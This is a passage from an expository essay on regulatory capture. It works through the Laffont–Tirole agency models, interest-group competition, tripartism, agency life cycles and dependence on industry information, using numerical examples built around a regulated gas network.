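If the theory is right, contracts should be closer to cost-plus where companies can easily reward the officials who watch them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences infers that such a low-powered contract need not be a sign of bad design, since it may be the best response to a threat of capture. The inference is valid, but these contracts are hard to use as evidence for the theory because they have other good explanations. For example, the Academy points out that when customers cannot judge quality before they buy, a company on a fixed price can save money by letting quality slip, so a regulator who cares about quality may prefer to reimburse costs.

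Politics can also produce a low-powered contract directly. Gagnepain and Ivaldi's *Economic Efficiency and Political Capture in Public Service Contracts* studies bus and tram services in 49 French urban areas from 1987 to 2001. In each area, an elected local authority hired one operator under either a fixed-price contract, which set the subsidy in advance, or a cost-plus contract, which covered any deficit. Fixed-price contracts made up 59 percent of the observations. Operators' owners stand to gain from fixed-price contracts because they keep what they save, while workers stand to gain from cost-plus contracts because these leave room for higher wages.

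Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated operators' costs and the authorities' choice of contract together, allowing each authority to give extra weight to profits or to costs, which include wages. A switch from a left-wing to a right-wing local government raised the estimated probability of a fixed-price contract from 0.47 to 0.84. Fixed-price contracts cost society about €3 million less in the average network. The gap shrank to about €1 million when they counted transfers to interest groups as a benefit, as a politician seeking those groups' votes would.

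They also tested and rejected the idea that the French contracts could have come from the carefully designed menu that Laffont and Tirole recommend. This isn't surprising, since by their account the local authorities lacked the expertise to judge how many buses a network needed. A cruder menu might be good enough. The Academy reports the economist William Rogerson's result that a choice between just one fixed-price and one cost-reimbursement contract can capture at least three quarters of the gains from the ideal menu, if ψ is quadratic and all cost levels in the range are equally likely.

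The French study is good evidence that a low-powered contract can itself be the favor. It provides little evidence on whether legislatures use such contracts to prevent collusion, because the elected authority dealt with the operator directly, with no separate agency between them. The evidence of influence is also indirect, since it is inferred from who governed and who owned the operator rather than from any observed bargain. A proper test of the prediction would compare similar companies under agencies that differ in how easily the companies can reward agency staff.

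### What happens when the assumptions fail

The French authorities chose contracts with their voters in mind, while the model's legislature cares only about the public. Laffont and Tirole call this assumption a first step and defend it in two ways. First, they argue that a reader can redraw the boundaries so that "the agency" means the regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" means the rest of the legislature. Second, they argue that the method works for any legislature that wants to control the outcome, whatever its aims.

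The first defense is better than it looks, because it lets the model cover a company that works through a few well-placed legislators. But neither defense helps if the company has won over a majority of legislators. Laffont and Tirole also admit that, by assuming a benevolent legislature, they cannot explain laws that limit what government may do, such as a ban on subsidies to an industry. A legislature that always acts for the public can only lose by limiting its own powers. Explaining such laws requires a legislature that people have reason to distrust, which is the subject of later work on political override.

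The side contract is also binding in the model. In the formal proof, the company and the agency agree on what each will report, and whoever breaks the agreement owes the other a large penalty, but no court would enforce that penalty. An engineer who writes "inconclusive" this spring in return for a job in three years cannot make the company keep its promise once the legislature has set its terms. If he doubts the promise, he will ask for more or refuse the deal, and the legislature can then offer a smaller reward for an honest report. The company must also know that he has found something. Laffont and Tirole assume that it does, or that he can show the company what he found.

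The form of payment matters more once promises can fail, because a firm can pay a bribe at the time of the report, but a job comes later. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, observe that economists often treat future jobs and bribes as substitutes, and they build a dynamic model to compare them. In the 1991 model, both enter through λf.

The assumption that the agency cannot fake evidence protects the company, because rewards for findings are safe only if somebody else can check them. Suppose the engineer could forge records showing good pipes. The $7.4 million reward would tempt him to do it, and he could also threaten to do it to a company whose pipes really were bad. If the legislature believed the forgery, it would ask the company to bring its bill down to $80 million for a payment of $20 million. By the formula for ψ, saving that much would cost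 the managers $45 million. A company that could not abandon its network would therefore pay up to $25 million a year to stop the report.

Much of what inspectors know is not hard evidence. An engineer may be fairly sure from long experience that a company is padding its costs, yet have no document that would convince a legislator. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) argues that economists should study this kind of information as well. In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's model, the supervisor has only soft information and dislikes risk. The best contract turns out to be the same as in a hard-information model with transfer costs, except that the transfer cost is no longer a given number. It depends on the stake, the accuracy of the supervisor's information and how much he dislikes risk.

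That preserves the form of the result but weakens exercises like the gas example, where λf stayed at 0.5 while the stake changed. Laffont and Tirole themselves show that the rule against tolerating payments can fail when information is soft. In a variant about which customers are cheaper to serve, the legislature sometimes does better by letting one group pay the company to tell the truth.

They also assume the parties meet only once, while real networks last for decades. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that when the parties meet again and the legislature cannot commit itself for the future, a company that reveals low costs this year will face tougher terms next year. The company therefore hides them, and the legislature may do better if it avoids learning too much. This implies a much larger stake in capture, because proof of good pipes would cost the company its rent every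 year until the pipes wear out. A reward based on one year's rent would not be enough to keep the engineer honest.

Finally, the legislature needs the gas even if the pipes are bad. If it could do without the network in that case, it could offer only terms that suit a company with good pipes and let any other company close. A company with good pipes would then earn nothing by posing as a high-cost one, so the rent would disappear and the agency would have nothing to sell. Laffont and Tirole find that this option becomes more attractive as interest groups find it easier to pay the agency. It is available to a government buying a weapons project or a new bridge, but not to a city with only one gas supplier.

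The agency in this model has no opinions, fears or reputation of its own, and whether it finds anything depends on luck and budget. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review that uses the same three-level scheme, turns to other models for a richer set of predictions, including models of lobbying with information and of coercive pressure.

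## Several interest groups at once: who organizes and who wins

So far only the gas company has been able to reward the engineer. Its customers and the people who live next to its plant also gain or lose from what he reports, but they can influence him only if they organize.

### Who gets organized

Mancur Olson, whose work Stigler drew on, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. A lower gas price benefits every customer, including those who did nothing to obtain it. Each customer therefore does best to let the others pay for the campaign. Economists call this free-riding.

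Suppose a price cut would save customers $20 million, and every $40,000 they spend on a campaign, up to $2 million, raises the chance of the cut by one percentage point. Each dollar they spend then brings them $5 in expected savings. If the customers are a million similar households, a household that gives a dollar gets back only a millionth of that $5. If they are three factories of equal size, a factory that gives a dollar gets back $1.67, so it will give even if the other two don't. With ten factories, the return is only 50 cents, so none would give alone, but ten managers can meet, agree to split the bill and notice who hasn't paid.

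In Laffont and Tirole's formula, a group of n members can raise at most its stake minus nf, where f is the cost of collecting money from each member. If f is $15, a million households with $20 million at stake can raise $5 million. If f is $20, they can raise nothing, while three factories with the same stake would lose only $60 to collection costs.

Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson thought this happened mainly when they could compel membership, as some unions do, or offer members something outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance.

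### Pressure and waste

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modeled competition between two sides that have already organized. One group seeks a subsidy, the taxpayers who would fund it resist, and both spend money on political pressure. Taxes and subsidies cause *deadweight costs* (losses that benefit nobody), so the taxpayers lose more than the subsidized group gains. Becker concluded that higher deadweight costs discourage the group from seeking the subsidy and encourage the taxpayers to oppose it.

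A contest much cruder than Becker's own model shows the effect. An industry would gain $20 million from a subsidy, and its chance of getting the subsidy equals its share of the total spending by the industry and its opponents. The results below assume that each side spends the amount that serves it best, given what the other spends.

| Taxpayers' loss | Industry spends | Taxpayers spend | Chance that the subsidy passes |
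|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | 50% |
| $30 million | $4.8 million | $7.2 million | 40% |
| $40 million | $4.4 million | $8.9 million | 33% |

Policies that correct a market failure have an advantage for the same reason. A clean-air rule worth $30 million to some people that costs others $20 million would pass 60 percent of the time. Becker therefore argued that competition among pressure groups explains both why governments correct market failures and why they favor the powerful.

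This competition protects the public only if the people who lose from a policy can oppose it effectively. If free-riding and poor organization wasted three-quarters of what taxpayers spent on opposition, the subsidy that costs them $40 million and brings the industry $20 million would pass two times out of three. Olson's argument implies that dispersed taxpayers will usually be this poorly organized, so wasteful policies should survive longest where each taxpayer pays only a small amount.

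### Bidding with a menu of offers

In Becker's model, a group pays for pressure whether or not it succeeds. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), a model of import tariffs, makes payment depend on the policy. Each organized group gives the politician a schedule of how much it will contribute for every policy he might choose. He compares the schedules, picks a policy and collects what the groups promised for it. Economists call this a menu auction. The politician also cares about public welfare, and the parameter *a* is the number of dollars in contributions that he values as much as one dollar of public welfare.

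A group loses nothing by making its offers match its interests exactly. If one price would earn an industry $1 million more than another, the industry offers the politician $1 million more to set that price. The politician then gives a dollar of gain to an organized group a weight of 1 + *a*, with 1 coming from the contribution and *a* from public welfare, while a dollar of gain to an unorganized group gets a weight of only *a*.

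In the worked example of Peltzman's model, consumers bought 1 − p units of a product that cost nothing to make, and a politician who put a weight of 0.6 on profit set the price at 0.25. The menu auction gives the same price if only the industry is organized and *a* is 2, because the politician then weighs profit and consumer surplus in the ratio 3 to 2. The industry earns 0.188 and needs to contribute only 0.063 to compensate the politician for the harm to public welfare. Consumers lose 0.219. The politician cares about this loss, but consumers are not organized, so they make no contributions that he could lose by raising the price.

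If the consumers organize too, both sides count equally and the price returns to zero, but the consumers must now contribute 0.125, since the politician could otherwise accept the industry's offer. If nobody had organized, the consumers would have had the same price without contributing anything. Only the politician is better off than in that case.

Neither model has a separate agency that could hide information. Dal Bó lists common agency models, in which several parties try to influence one decision-maker, among the alternatives to the three-level scheme. The menu auction is a common agency model.

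### What each group wants the agency to hide

When Laffont and Tirole put several groups into their model, they found that willingness to pay no longer determines who has power. A group can pay the agency only to stay silent, so money doesn't help a group that benefits from the truth.

Suppose the gas company can vary how much gas it makes, and its plant pollutes the air. The people who live nearby neither buy the gas nor pay the taxes that support the company, and they want the plant to produce less. When the agency finds nothing, the legislature asks a company with bad pipes for less effort, to limit the rent of a company with good ones. Less effort makes each unit of gas more expensive, so the company sells less. The air is therefore cleaner if the agency doesn't report bad pipes. If the pipes are good, the company makes the same amount whatever the agency reports.

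| Group | If the agency has proof of good pipes | If the agency has proof of bad pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Wants it hidden, to keep its rent | Doesn't mind |
| Nearby residents | Don't mind | Want it hidden, to keep output low |
| Gas customers | Don't mind | Want it reported, to raise output and lower the price |

The customers have no reason to pay for silence in either case, however rich or well organized they are. The engineer could try to extort money from them by threatening to hide what he knows, but if they refused, he would still be better off reporting it and collecting his reward from the legislature. Laffont and Tirole note that the threat could work if he had a reputation for carrying out threats at his own expense.

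They conclude that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation under which the legislature knows much less than the company. Here, a group has power if the legislature must change its rules because the group could organize, even if the change hurts the group. The same environmentalists can have this power over one plant and not over another. If a plant can reduce pollution only by producing less, they benefit from the legislature's ignorance. If the plant can install filters instead, they don't benefit from it and are in the same position as the gas customers. When filters are cheap, the legislature orders the same amount of filtering whatever the agency reports. When filters are expensive, the environmentalists want the agency to report that they are, because the legislature would order even less filtering if the agency found nothing.

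The groups' pressures also add up, whereas in Becker's contest they work against each other. To keep the engineer honest, the legislature must now reward him for proof of bad pipes as well as good ones. It can make the new reward smaller by raising the output it sets when the agency finds nothing, so that this is closer to the output it sets after proof of bad pipes. With more gas to produce, every cent saved per unit matters more, so the legislature asks a company with bad pipes for more effort, which increases the rent of a company with good ones. In this model, better organized residents therefore make the company more profitable. The result can reverse if the legislature can do without the gas, because strong residents may then persuade it to close any company with bad pipes, which eliminates the rent.

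All this depends on the assumption that an agency can help a group only by hiding evidence. A real agency also chooses which plants to inspect first and how fast to work, and customers could reward it for those choices.

### Why everyone may pay the same price

Customers can gain power in the model when their interests conflict. Suppose the company serves a town and some hill villages, and one group costs $2 more per unit to supply. The company and its customers know which group it is, but the legislature doesn't. Ideally, the legislature would charge that group more. If the customers in that group can organize, they will pay the company to claim that they cost less to supply.

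Suppose each place buys about 10 million units, and a $2 price difference leads the cheaper place to buy 200,000 more. Switching the prices is worth about $20 million to the expensive customers. It costs the company $400,000, because those 200,000 extra units now go to people who cost $2 more to serve. If the cost difference is only $1, the switch is still worth about $10 million but costs the company just $100,000, because the number of extra units halves too. As the difference narrows, the cost of lying falls much faster than the gain. Laffont and Tirole show that when the difference is small, the legislature does best to charge everyone the same price, so that the cheap customers subsidize the expensive ones. When the difference is large enough, lying costs too much and the legislature can charge separate prices.

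In one possible example, coal shippers who depended on a single railroad fought successfully to limit price discrimination. Uniform prices are weak evidence for the theory, though, because they are also easier to bill and many voters consider them fair.

### Who changes American rules

US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite written comments before they issue the final version. The comments record who asked for what, so researchers can compare those requests with the changes the agency made.

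In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as businesses' share of the commenters rose. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied the White House Office of Management and Budget's review of more than 1,500 agency rules. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

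This fits Olson's prediction about which groups take part and which get results. It is not yet evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the businesses may have been right. It also hardly tests Laffont and Tirole's claim about silence, since a comment puts information on the public record.

One result does fit their view that an agency has more freedom when the legislature isn't watching. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) analyzed 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, but attention from the president did not.

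Other evidence suggests that groups outside business also have influence. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Maraam Dwidar of the University of Texas used automated text analysis on many rulemakings and found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that policy historians often credit significant policy changes to advocacy groups claiming to represent the public, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. Businesses could easily be influential too, because historians write about major new laws but are unlikely to notice when a company gets a threshold moved in a final rule or stops a proposal before anyone publishes it.

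### A seat for a third party

Laffont and Tirole mention in a footnote that better organized consumers might improve regulation if they brought information about the industry and checked on the agency. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) build on a similar idea in *Responsive Regulation*. They think regulators get better results when they cooperate with companies they deal with repeatedly, but that this familiarity also makes capture and corruption easier. Their solution, *tripartism*, would let a public interest group see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

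In a unionized factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive the report. If the inspector failed to act on a dangerous machine, the representative could take the case to court. Ayres and Braithwaite report that most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. They intend the scheme for enforcing existing rules and accept that writing rules would require wider participation. The group need not be selfless, and they suggest that flour millers might be the best watchdog over a cozy arrangement that keeps wheat expensive.

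A company could capture the group too. Their first reply to this objection is that each additional capture adds to the cost. In an example they take from the political scientist John Scholz, a company spends $2 million on controlling sulfur pollution if it cooperates, and $1 million if it evades the rules under a lenient agency, so leniency is worth $1 million to it. If winning over each watchdog costs $400,000 (an invented figure), the company gains by capturing the agency alone, or the agency and one group, but not the agency and two groups.

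Their second reply is that rivals can replace a group that sells out, or members can replace its leaders. They call this *contestable guardianship*. The threat that a group will turn up may be enough. *Tripartism* (1991), an article that preceded the book, reports that an Australian consumer federation sat on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards, but asked other committees to send it their drafts and minutes so that it could join later. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* counters that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtle and varied interest groups' influence is. The calculation with $400,000 per watchdog is open to this criticism, because a company may win over several groups at once by shaping what they all believe.

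The opposite danger is a zealous group that punishes companies even when they cooperate. A union leader may win more votes through a glorious defeat than through a quiet settlement, and an environmental group may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding these groups causes much of this behavior. In Scholz's example, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons of sulfur whether the company is cooperating (125 instead of 100) or cheating (75 instead of 50), so a group that cannot tell which is happening will always demand strictness. If the group can see the records, it can reward cooperation and keep the company cooperating in later years. A zealous group would also have to convince a judge against the evidence of both the regulator and the company.

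The evidence for this reply is thin. Ayres and Braithwaite point to powerful union federations in Australia and Sweden that preferred cooperation to short-term victories. They also discuss Scholz's study of 34 American states, which found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labor was more involved. They answer that poor enforcement may have caused the involvement, and that Scholz measured involvement by complaints per worker, which is very different from a direct role in regulation. Both points are fair, but they leave the question open, and Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* supports them with a formal model in which activists know less than the regulator and cause waste, but may still benefit society by disciplining a captured regulator.

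*Empowering Stakeholders* argues that such collaboration works only when the issue is local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and the mainstream groups can keep fringe groups out. The last condition conflicts with contestable guardianship, which relies on outsiders being able to take the seat. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a similar problem when it negotiated rules directly with selected groups, and critics complained that others were shut out.

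Laffont and Tirole's analysis suggests giving a seat to a group that would gain if the agency reported its evidence. In the gas example, customers would want the agency to report proof of bad pipes, while nearby residents would gain from its silence. Giving the residents a seat would not help the legislature learn about the pipes, even if their concern about pollution were sincere.

The people who would benefit most from disclosure are often the least organized. Ayres and Braithwaite consider corporate tax a hard case because it is unclear which group would take the seat. They want the state to pay for technical experts where the weaker side cannot afford them. In the notes to their article, they mention a proposal by the political scientist Philippe Schmitter to give every citizen vouchers that direct public money to groups of their choice. The state could then give the seat to the group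 that collected the most, and no household would have to spend its own money on a campaign.

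## Why agencies may grow closer to industry with age

A public campaign that wins a new regulatory law usually breaks up soon afterwards, but the companies the law regulates keep their lawyers and lobbyists. The political scientist Marver Bernstein used this contrast as the basis for a theory of how agencies age in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), a critical study of the commissions that regulated much of American business.

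Bernstein divided the life of a commission into four stages. In *gestation*, which can last 20 years or more, people harmed by an industry's practices press for a law, and Congress eventually passes a vague compromise. In its *youth*, the commission has a crusading spirit but little experience, and faces companies with skilled lawyers. Its supporters think they have won and turn to other causes. In *maturity*, the commission avoids conflict, follows its own precedents and behaves more like a manager of the industry than a policeman. In *old age*, it works slowly, protects the existing companies and struggles to get money from Congress, until a scandal or an emergency exposes its failure.

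In this theory, the commissioners hear from the railroads every week and hardly ever from farmers, and a congressman gains few votes by defending the commission against the railroads. The commission can therefore grow closer to the industry without anyone making a side contract.

Posner thought this was a hypothesis with no theory to explain it. He asked why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not have prevented its creation, and why the industry's customers could not capture it instead. He also could not see which industry the hypothesis predicted would capture an agency that regulated several. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, oversaw railroads, truckers and barge lines that competed with each other.

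Posner also sketched his own life cycle for agencies. A legislature creates an agency when it cares about a problem, but then other problems arrive. It cannot handle them all by adding members, because bargaining becomes much harder as the number of bargainers grows, so it spends less and less time on the agencies it already has. In this account, the scarce resource is the legislature's time rather than the public's interest. Posner admitted that evidence might not be able to distinguish his version from some theories of capture.

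### A promise that no court will enforce

The static model of the gas network assumes that the bargain between the company and the engineer is binding. Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999) drops this assumption. In his model, capture comes from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency, and a side contract holds only while both sides gain more from continuing than from cheating. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, Martimort wanted to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time and where the transfer cost comes from.

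A game much simpler than Martimort's shows the condition for keeping a promise. Suppose the agency inspects a different part of the network each year, so that one year's findings say nothing about the next. Each year the engineer finds proof of good pipes with probability x. If he hides it, the company keeps its rent S, and at the end of the year it owes him a reward that costs it b. By then the legislature has already set its terms, so the company could simply not pay. But no engineer would trust it again. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, the company keeps its word only if

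b ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]·x·(S − b)

The left side is what the company saves by cheating. The right side is the value of all future silence, after paying for it. Solving for b gives

b ≤ S·δx/(1 − δ + δx)

In the earlier example, the pipes were good half the time and the engineer found proof half the time, so x is 0.25. With δ = 0.9, the company can credibly promise to spend 0.225/0.325, or 69 percent, of its stake. If it expects to sell the network soon, so that δ is only 0.5, the figure falls to 20 percent. If δ stays at 0.9 but proof turns up only one year in twenty, the figure is 31 percent.

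The engineer has to care about the future too, because he stays silent now and is paid later. If he values next year's dollar at 50 cents, the company must promise him twice what he would accept today. Paying him in advance would shift the risk to the company, because he could take the money and report the pipes anyway.

The legislature can therefore stop the bargain with a smaller reward for honest reports than in the static model, provided everyone expects it to keep paying that reward. Martimort assumes that the legislature cannot commit to future payments. This matters because if the company expected the rewards to stop next year, it could buy the agency's silence cheaply from then on, and would lose more by breaking its promise to the agency now. With δ = 0.9 and x = 0.25, the company could then credibly promise its whole stake this year.

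### How trust builds up

An agency's age can matter because it changes what people know, though age does not enter the inequality itself. In Martimort's model, how regulation changes over time depends on what all three parties know and how patient they are. A new agency's staff have never seen the company reward anyone, but after thirty years, the agency's staff may know a dozen former colleagues with comfortable jobs there. De Chiara and Schwarz stress that hiring is public, so each appointment can show later regulators that the company rewards leniency.

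Suppose that engineers at a new agency think there is a 40 percent chance that the company will keep its promise, and engineers at an old one think the chance is 90 percent. As before, the company spends $1.50 for each dollar of benefit to the engineer. The expected share of the company's stake that reaches the engineer is then 0.69 × 0.4/1.5, or 18 percent, at the new agency and 42 percent at the old one. The formula for the legislature's best contract still works if this share replaces 1/(1 + λf), as long as everyone expects the legislature to offer the same reward every year. The amounts in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

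| Situation | Share of the stake that reaches the engineer | Reward for proof of good pipes | Savings asked of a company with bad pipes | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | 18% | 2.3 | 34.5 | 1.21 |
| Old agency | 42% | 4.9 | 33.5 | 1.42 |
| Side contract that always binds | 67% | 7.4 | 32.3 | 1.63 |

As the agency ages, the legislature pays more for proof and rewrites the company's terms so that less money depends on the agency's report. The company's stake falls from $12.3 million to $11.7 million. In these models, an agency's discretion is how much its reports change what happens to the company, so an old agency has less discretion. Compared with having no agency, the new agency is worth $0.87 million a year and the old one $0.66 million, about a quarter less.

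The engineers in this illustration can't learn that the company rewards its friends unless it sometimes does so. If the legislature always prevented collusion, their trust would have to come from somewhere else, such as the company's treatment of officials in another region. De Chiara and Schwarz avoid this problem because their legislature sometimes prefers to tolerate capture, whereas Martimort studies contracts that always prevent it.

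### Where Bernstein and Martimort disagree

Bernstein and Martimort both expect old agencies to perform worse, but they disagree about how the legislature behaves. In Bernstein's account, Congress has lost interest, so an old commission should be short of money and attention. In Martimort's model, the legislature watches closely and has tightened the rules because it knows that the agency and the company have become used to each other. Bernstein would therefore blame an old agency's rigid procedures on neglect, while Martimort would see them as a sensible defense against that familiarity.

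The two accounts also differ on what would restore the agency's independence. In Bernstein's account, the public has to start paying attention again. In the repeated game, anything that makes the agency's relationship with the company less valuable is enough, even if no voter notices. For example, the company might be close to bankruptcy, or the agency might start dealing with it much less often.

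The effect of replacing staff is less clear. All the parties in Martimort's model are long-lived, so moving an engineer to other work would end the relationship the bargain depends on. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, each regulator serves only briefly, but collusion can still survive because the company is long-lived and every new regulator can see whom the company has hired. Rotation should therefore work better against private favors than against job offers.

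In a repeated game, the number of dealings between an agency and a firm matters more than the number of years. A patent office that handles thousands of applications from the same law firm could quickly reach the stage Bernstein called old age. So could a three-year-old AI safety institute that keeps testing the same few companies' models. An agency that inspects each plant once in a generation might never reach it.

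### What happened to real agencies

An agency that favors its industry today may have done so from the start or may have begun later. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, points out that researchers can distinguish the two only by tracking who benefits over the agency's whole life. Much of the evidence for capture comes from a single period, so it cannot show whether agencies grow closer to industry as they age.

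The Interstate Commerce Commission, which should be the model case, fits Bernstein's sequence badly. The railroads supported the original act of 1887, and Posner notes that later amendments, which Congress typically passed at the commission's request, were if anything less favorable to them. For instance, the commission was almost 20 years old when the Hepburn Act of 1906 gave it the power to set maximum rates.

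The most direct test is Meier and Plumlee's *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (1978), which followed eight regulatory agencies over their entire lives. It examined each agency's political support, relations with interest groups and rigidity. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose support, and they became neither more captured nor more rigid.

Eight agencies are too few to rule out a weak tendency, but the result is hard to reconcile with a regular life cycle. Martimort's model can accommodate the finding on capture, because a legislature that takes precautions should prevent it. But those precautions should also make regulation more rigid over time, and Meier and Plumlee found no such trend. His best reply is that an agency's own habits may stay flexible while the legislature tightens the terms that companies face, and a study of organizational rigidity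 could miss this.

Studies of individual regulators' tenure also test the theory. If trust builds through repeated dealings, officials who expect to stay longer should be more lenient. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) studied US state utility commissions and the electric companies they regulate. Using data on commissioners' terms, she soundly rejected the capture hypothesis in favor of one based on fear of criticism. This counts against the simplest version of the repeated bargain. However, the company's relationship may be mainly with permanent staff, so a commissioner's official term is a rough measure of it.

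Bernstein himself complained in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) of a "conspicuous shortage of empirical studies" and said that scholars had rarely examined what regulation did to companies or consumers. He did find signs of political neglect, since recent presidents had given commission appointments low priority.

The same article suggests that some agencies may be close to industry from the start. Bernstein wrote that when an agency's purpose is public safety, its idea of the public interest tends to converge with companies' business interests, because no company wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. He added that the line between regulating an industry and promoting it can blur when the technology is new and changing fast.

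None of this evidence measures how long a particular inspector has dealt with a particular company. A better test of Martimort's mechanism would track pairs of inspectors and companies for years to see whether inspectors report fewer problems as the relationship lengthens, compared with newcomers inspecting the same plants.

### Scandals and elections

The life-cycle theory that Weingast tested treats capture by industry as an agency's final stage, although Bernstein allowed that a scandal could end an agency's old age. Weingast instead proposed *political cycles*, in which legislators respond to any group whose members vote on the issue, even an unorganized one. The agency turns to the industry when a mass movement fades, and turns back if a new movement forms.

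Weingast tested this with congressional budgets. He argued that an agency spends more when it serves unorganized people than when it serves an organized industry, so its budget should indicate whom Congress wants it to help. He applied the test to consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. Political cycles described every case better than the alternatives, except the Food and Drug Administration, which none of the theories explained.

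Weingast called his results preliminary, and in some of these cases the budgets are weak evidence about aging. His figures for the Consumer Product Safety Commission cover only 1974–1976, and those for the workplace safety agency only 1972–1976, when both agencies were very young. The Federal Trade Commission is a better test of revival, since it was 50 years old when his figures for it began in 1964. Critics, including a group led by Ralph Nader, attacked its idleness in 1969, and it became much more active on behalf of consumers in the following years.

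Crises have revived other old agencies too. The Food and Drug Administration traces its powers to a 1906 law. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Cases like these show that decline can be reversed. They don't show that revival is common, because historians pay less attention to agencies that stay captured.

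The repeated game suggests that the risk of future scandals makes silence harder to buy even in quiet years. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that a scandal will end the bargain for good, the company multiplies its future gains by a further 0.8 for each year ahead. With δ = 0.9 and x = 0.25, the share of its stake that it can credibly promise drops from 69 percent to 39 percent.

Whether elections have the same effect depends on how independent the agency is. Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) find that independence makes capture harder to deter, although it also stabilizes policy because neither the present majority nor a later one can easily move policy toward its own ideal. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* attributes the added risk of capture to timing. An agency that depends on the government can collude with the company only after an election, whereas an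 independent agency can also make a bargain beforehand that covers whichever side wins.

Such a bargain is attractive when larger favors are disproportionately expensive to deliver. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving an official a benefit worth $4 million costs the company $16 million, while a benefit worth $2 million costs it $4 million. If two parties are equally likely to win an election, giving the larger benefit only when one particular party wins costs the company $8 million on average. Giving the smaller benefit whoever wins costs $4 million and provides the official with the same average benefit. His reward then stays the same after a change of government, so an election alone gives him no reason to start reporting what he finds.

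## Influence without payment: dependence on industry information and a shared outlook

An agency can also side with a company without any bargain, because its staff believe the company is right. They may depend on the company for information, or they may have come to see the industry as its managers do.

### When only the company knows what a rule would do

*Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) begins with three responses to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Some reformers wanted the US government to break up the large banks. Their opponents wanted it to leave the industry alone and, at most, stop taxpayers from paying for failed firms. Congress took a middle course and gave the regulatory agencies more power and capacity, which works only if the agencies can understand what banks do. As Moss and Carpenter summarize McCarty's model, in a sufficiently complex field even an agency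 that cares only about the public may end up favoring the industry, because it needs specialized information that only the industry has.

He developed the argument in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In its model, the firm knows what each policy would do, but the agency can learn about this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants.

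A calculation much cruder than McCarty's model shows why. Suppose the gas company installs software that controls the pressure in its pipes, and the agency must choose a safety rule for the software. The result of each rule is a point on a line, where 0 is best for the public and 3 is best for the company. The public's loss is the square of the distance from 0. The agency can see the result of the company's own proposal, because the company already follows it, but cannot predict the result of any other rule. If the agency wrote its own rule, the result would miss 0 by some typical amount. The agency therefore accepts any proposal whose result is no farther from 0 than that, and the company offers the one it likes best.

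| Agency's typical error with its own rule | Public's average loss from that rule | Where the company's proposal lands | Public's loss from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 9 |

The agency always chooses the better of its two options, but the company still gets everything it wants once the agency's typical error reaches 3. In the last row, accepting the proposal is far better for the public than a blind guess. Moss and Carpenter make the same point about McCarty's model, in which relying on industry can be better for the public than either banning an activity or leaving it unregulated.

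The agency's alternatives matter even if it never uses them. If it could ban the software at a loss to the public of 6, the company could offer nothing beyond about 2.4, the square root of 6. Expertise has a similar effect. If the agency hired engineers who reduced its typical error from 5 to 2, the public's loss would fall from 9 to 4, although the agency would still adopt the company's proposal every time. Someone who judged the agency by how often it agreed with the company would see no improvement. (An AI safety institute that can test a model only on the terms its developer sets may have equally poor alternatives.)

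An agency that is hostile to the industry may learn less. In the 2017 model, a firm invests less in regulating itself if the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns to impose a policy the firm dislikes. According to Wallach, the earlier chapter concludes that a legislature might prefer an agency sympathetic to the firms. *Harnessing Industry Influence* (Tai 2019) describes a similar trade-off, in which companies pay to produce information partly because it gives them influence, so an agency that shuts out their influence also loses some of the information. A legislature acting entirely in the public interest could therefore create a friendly agency on purpose.

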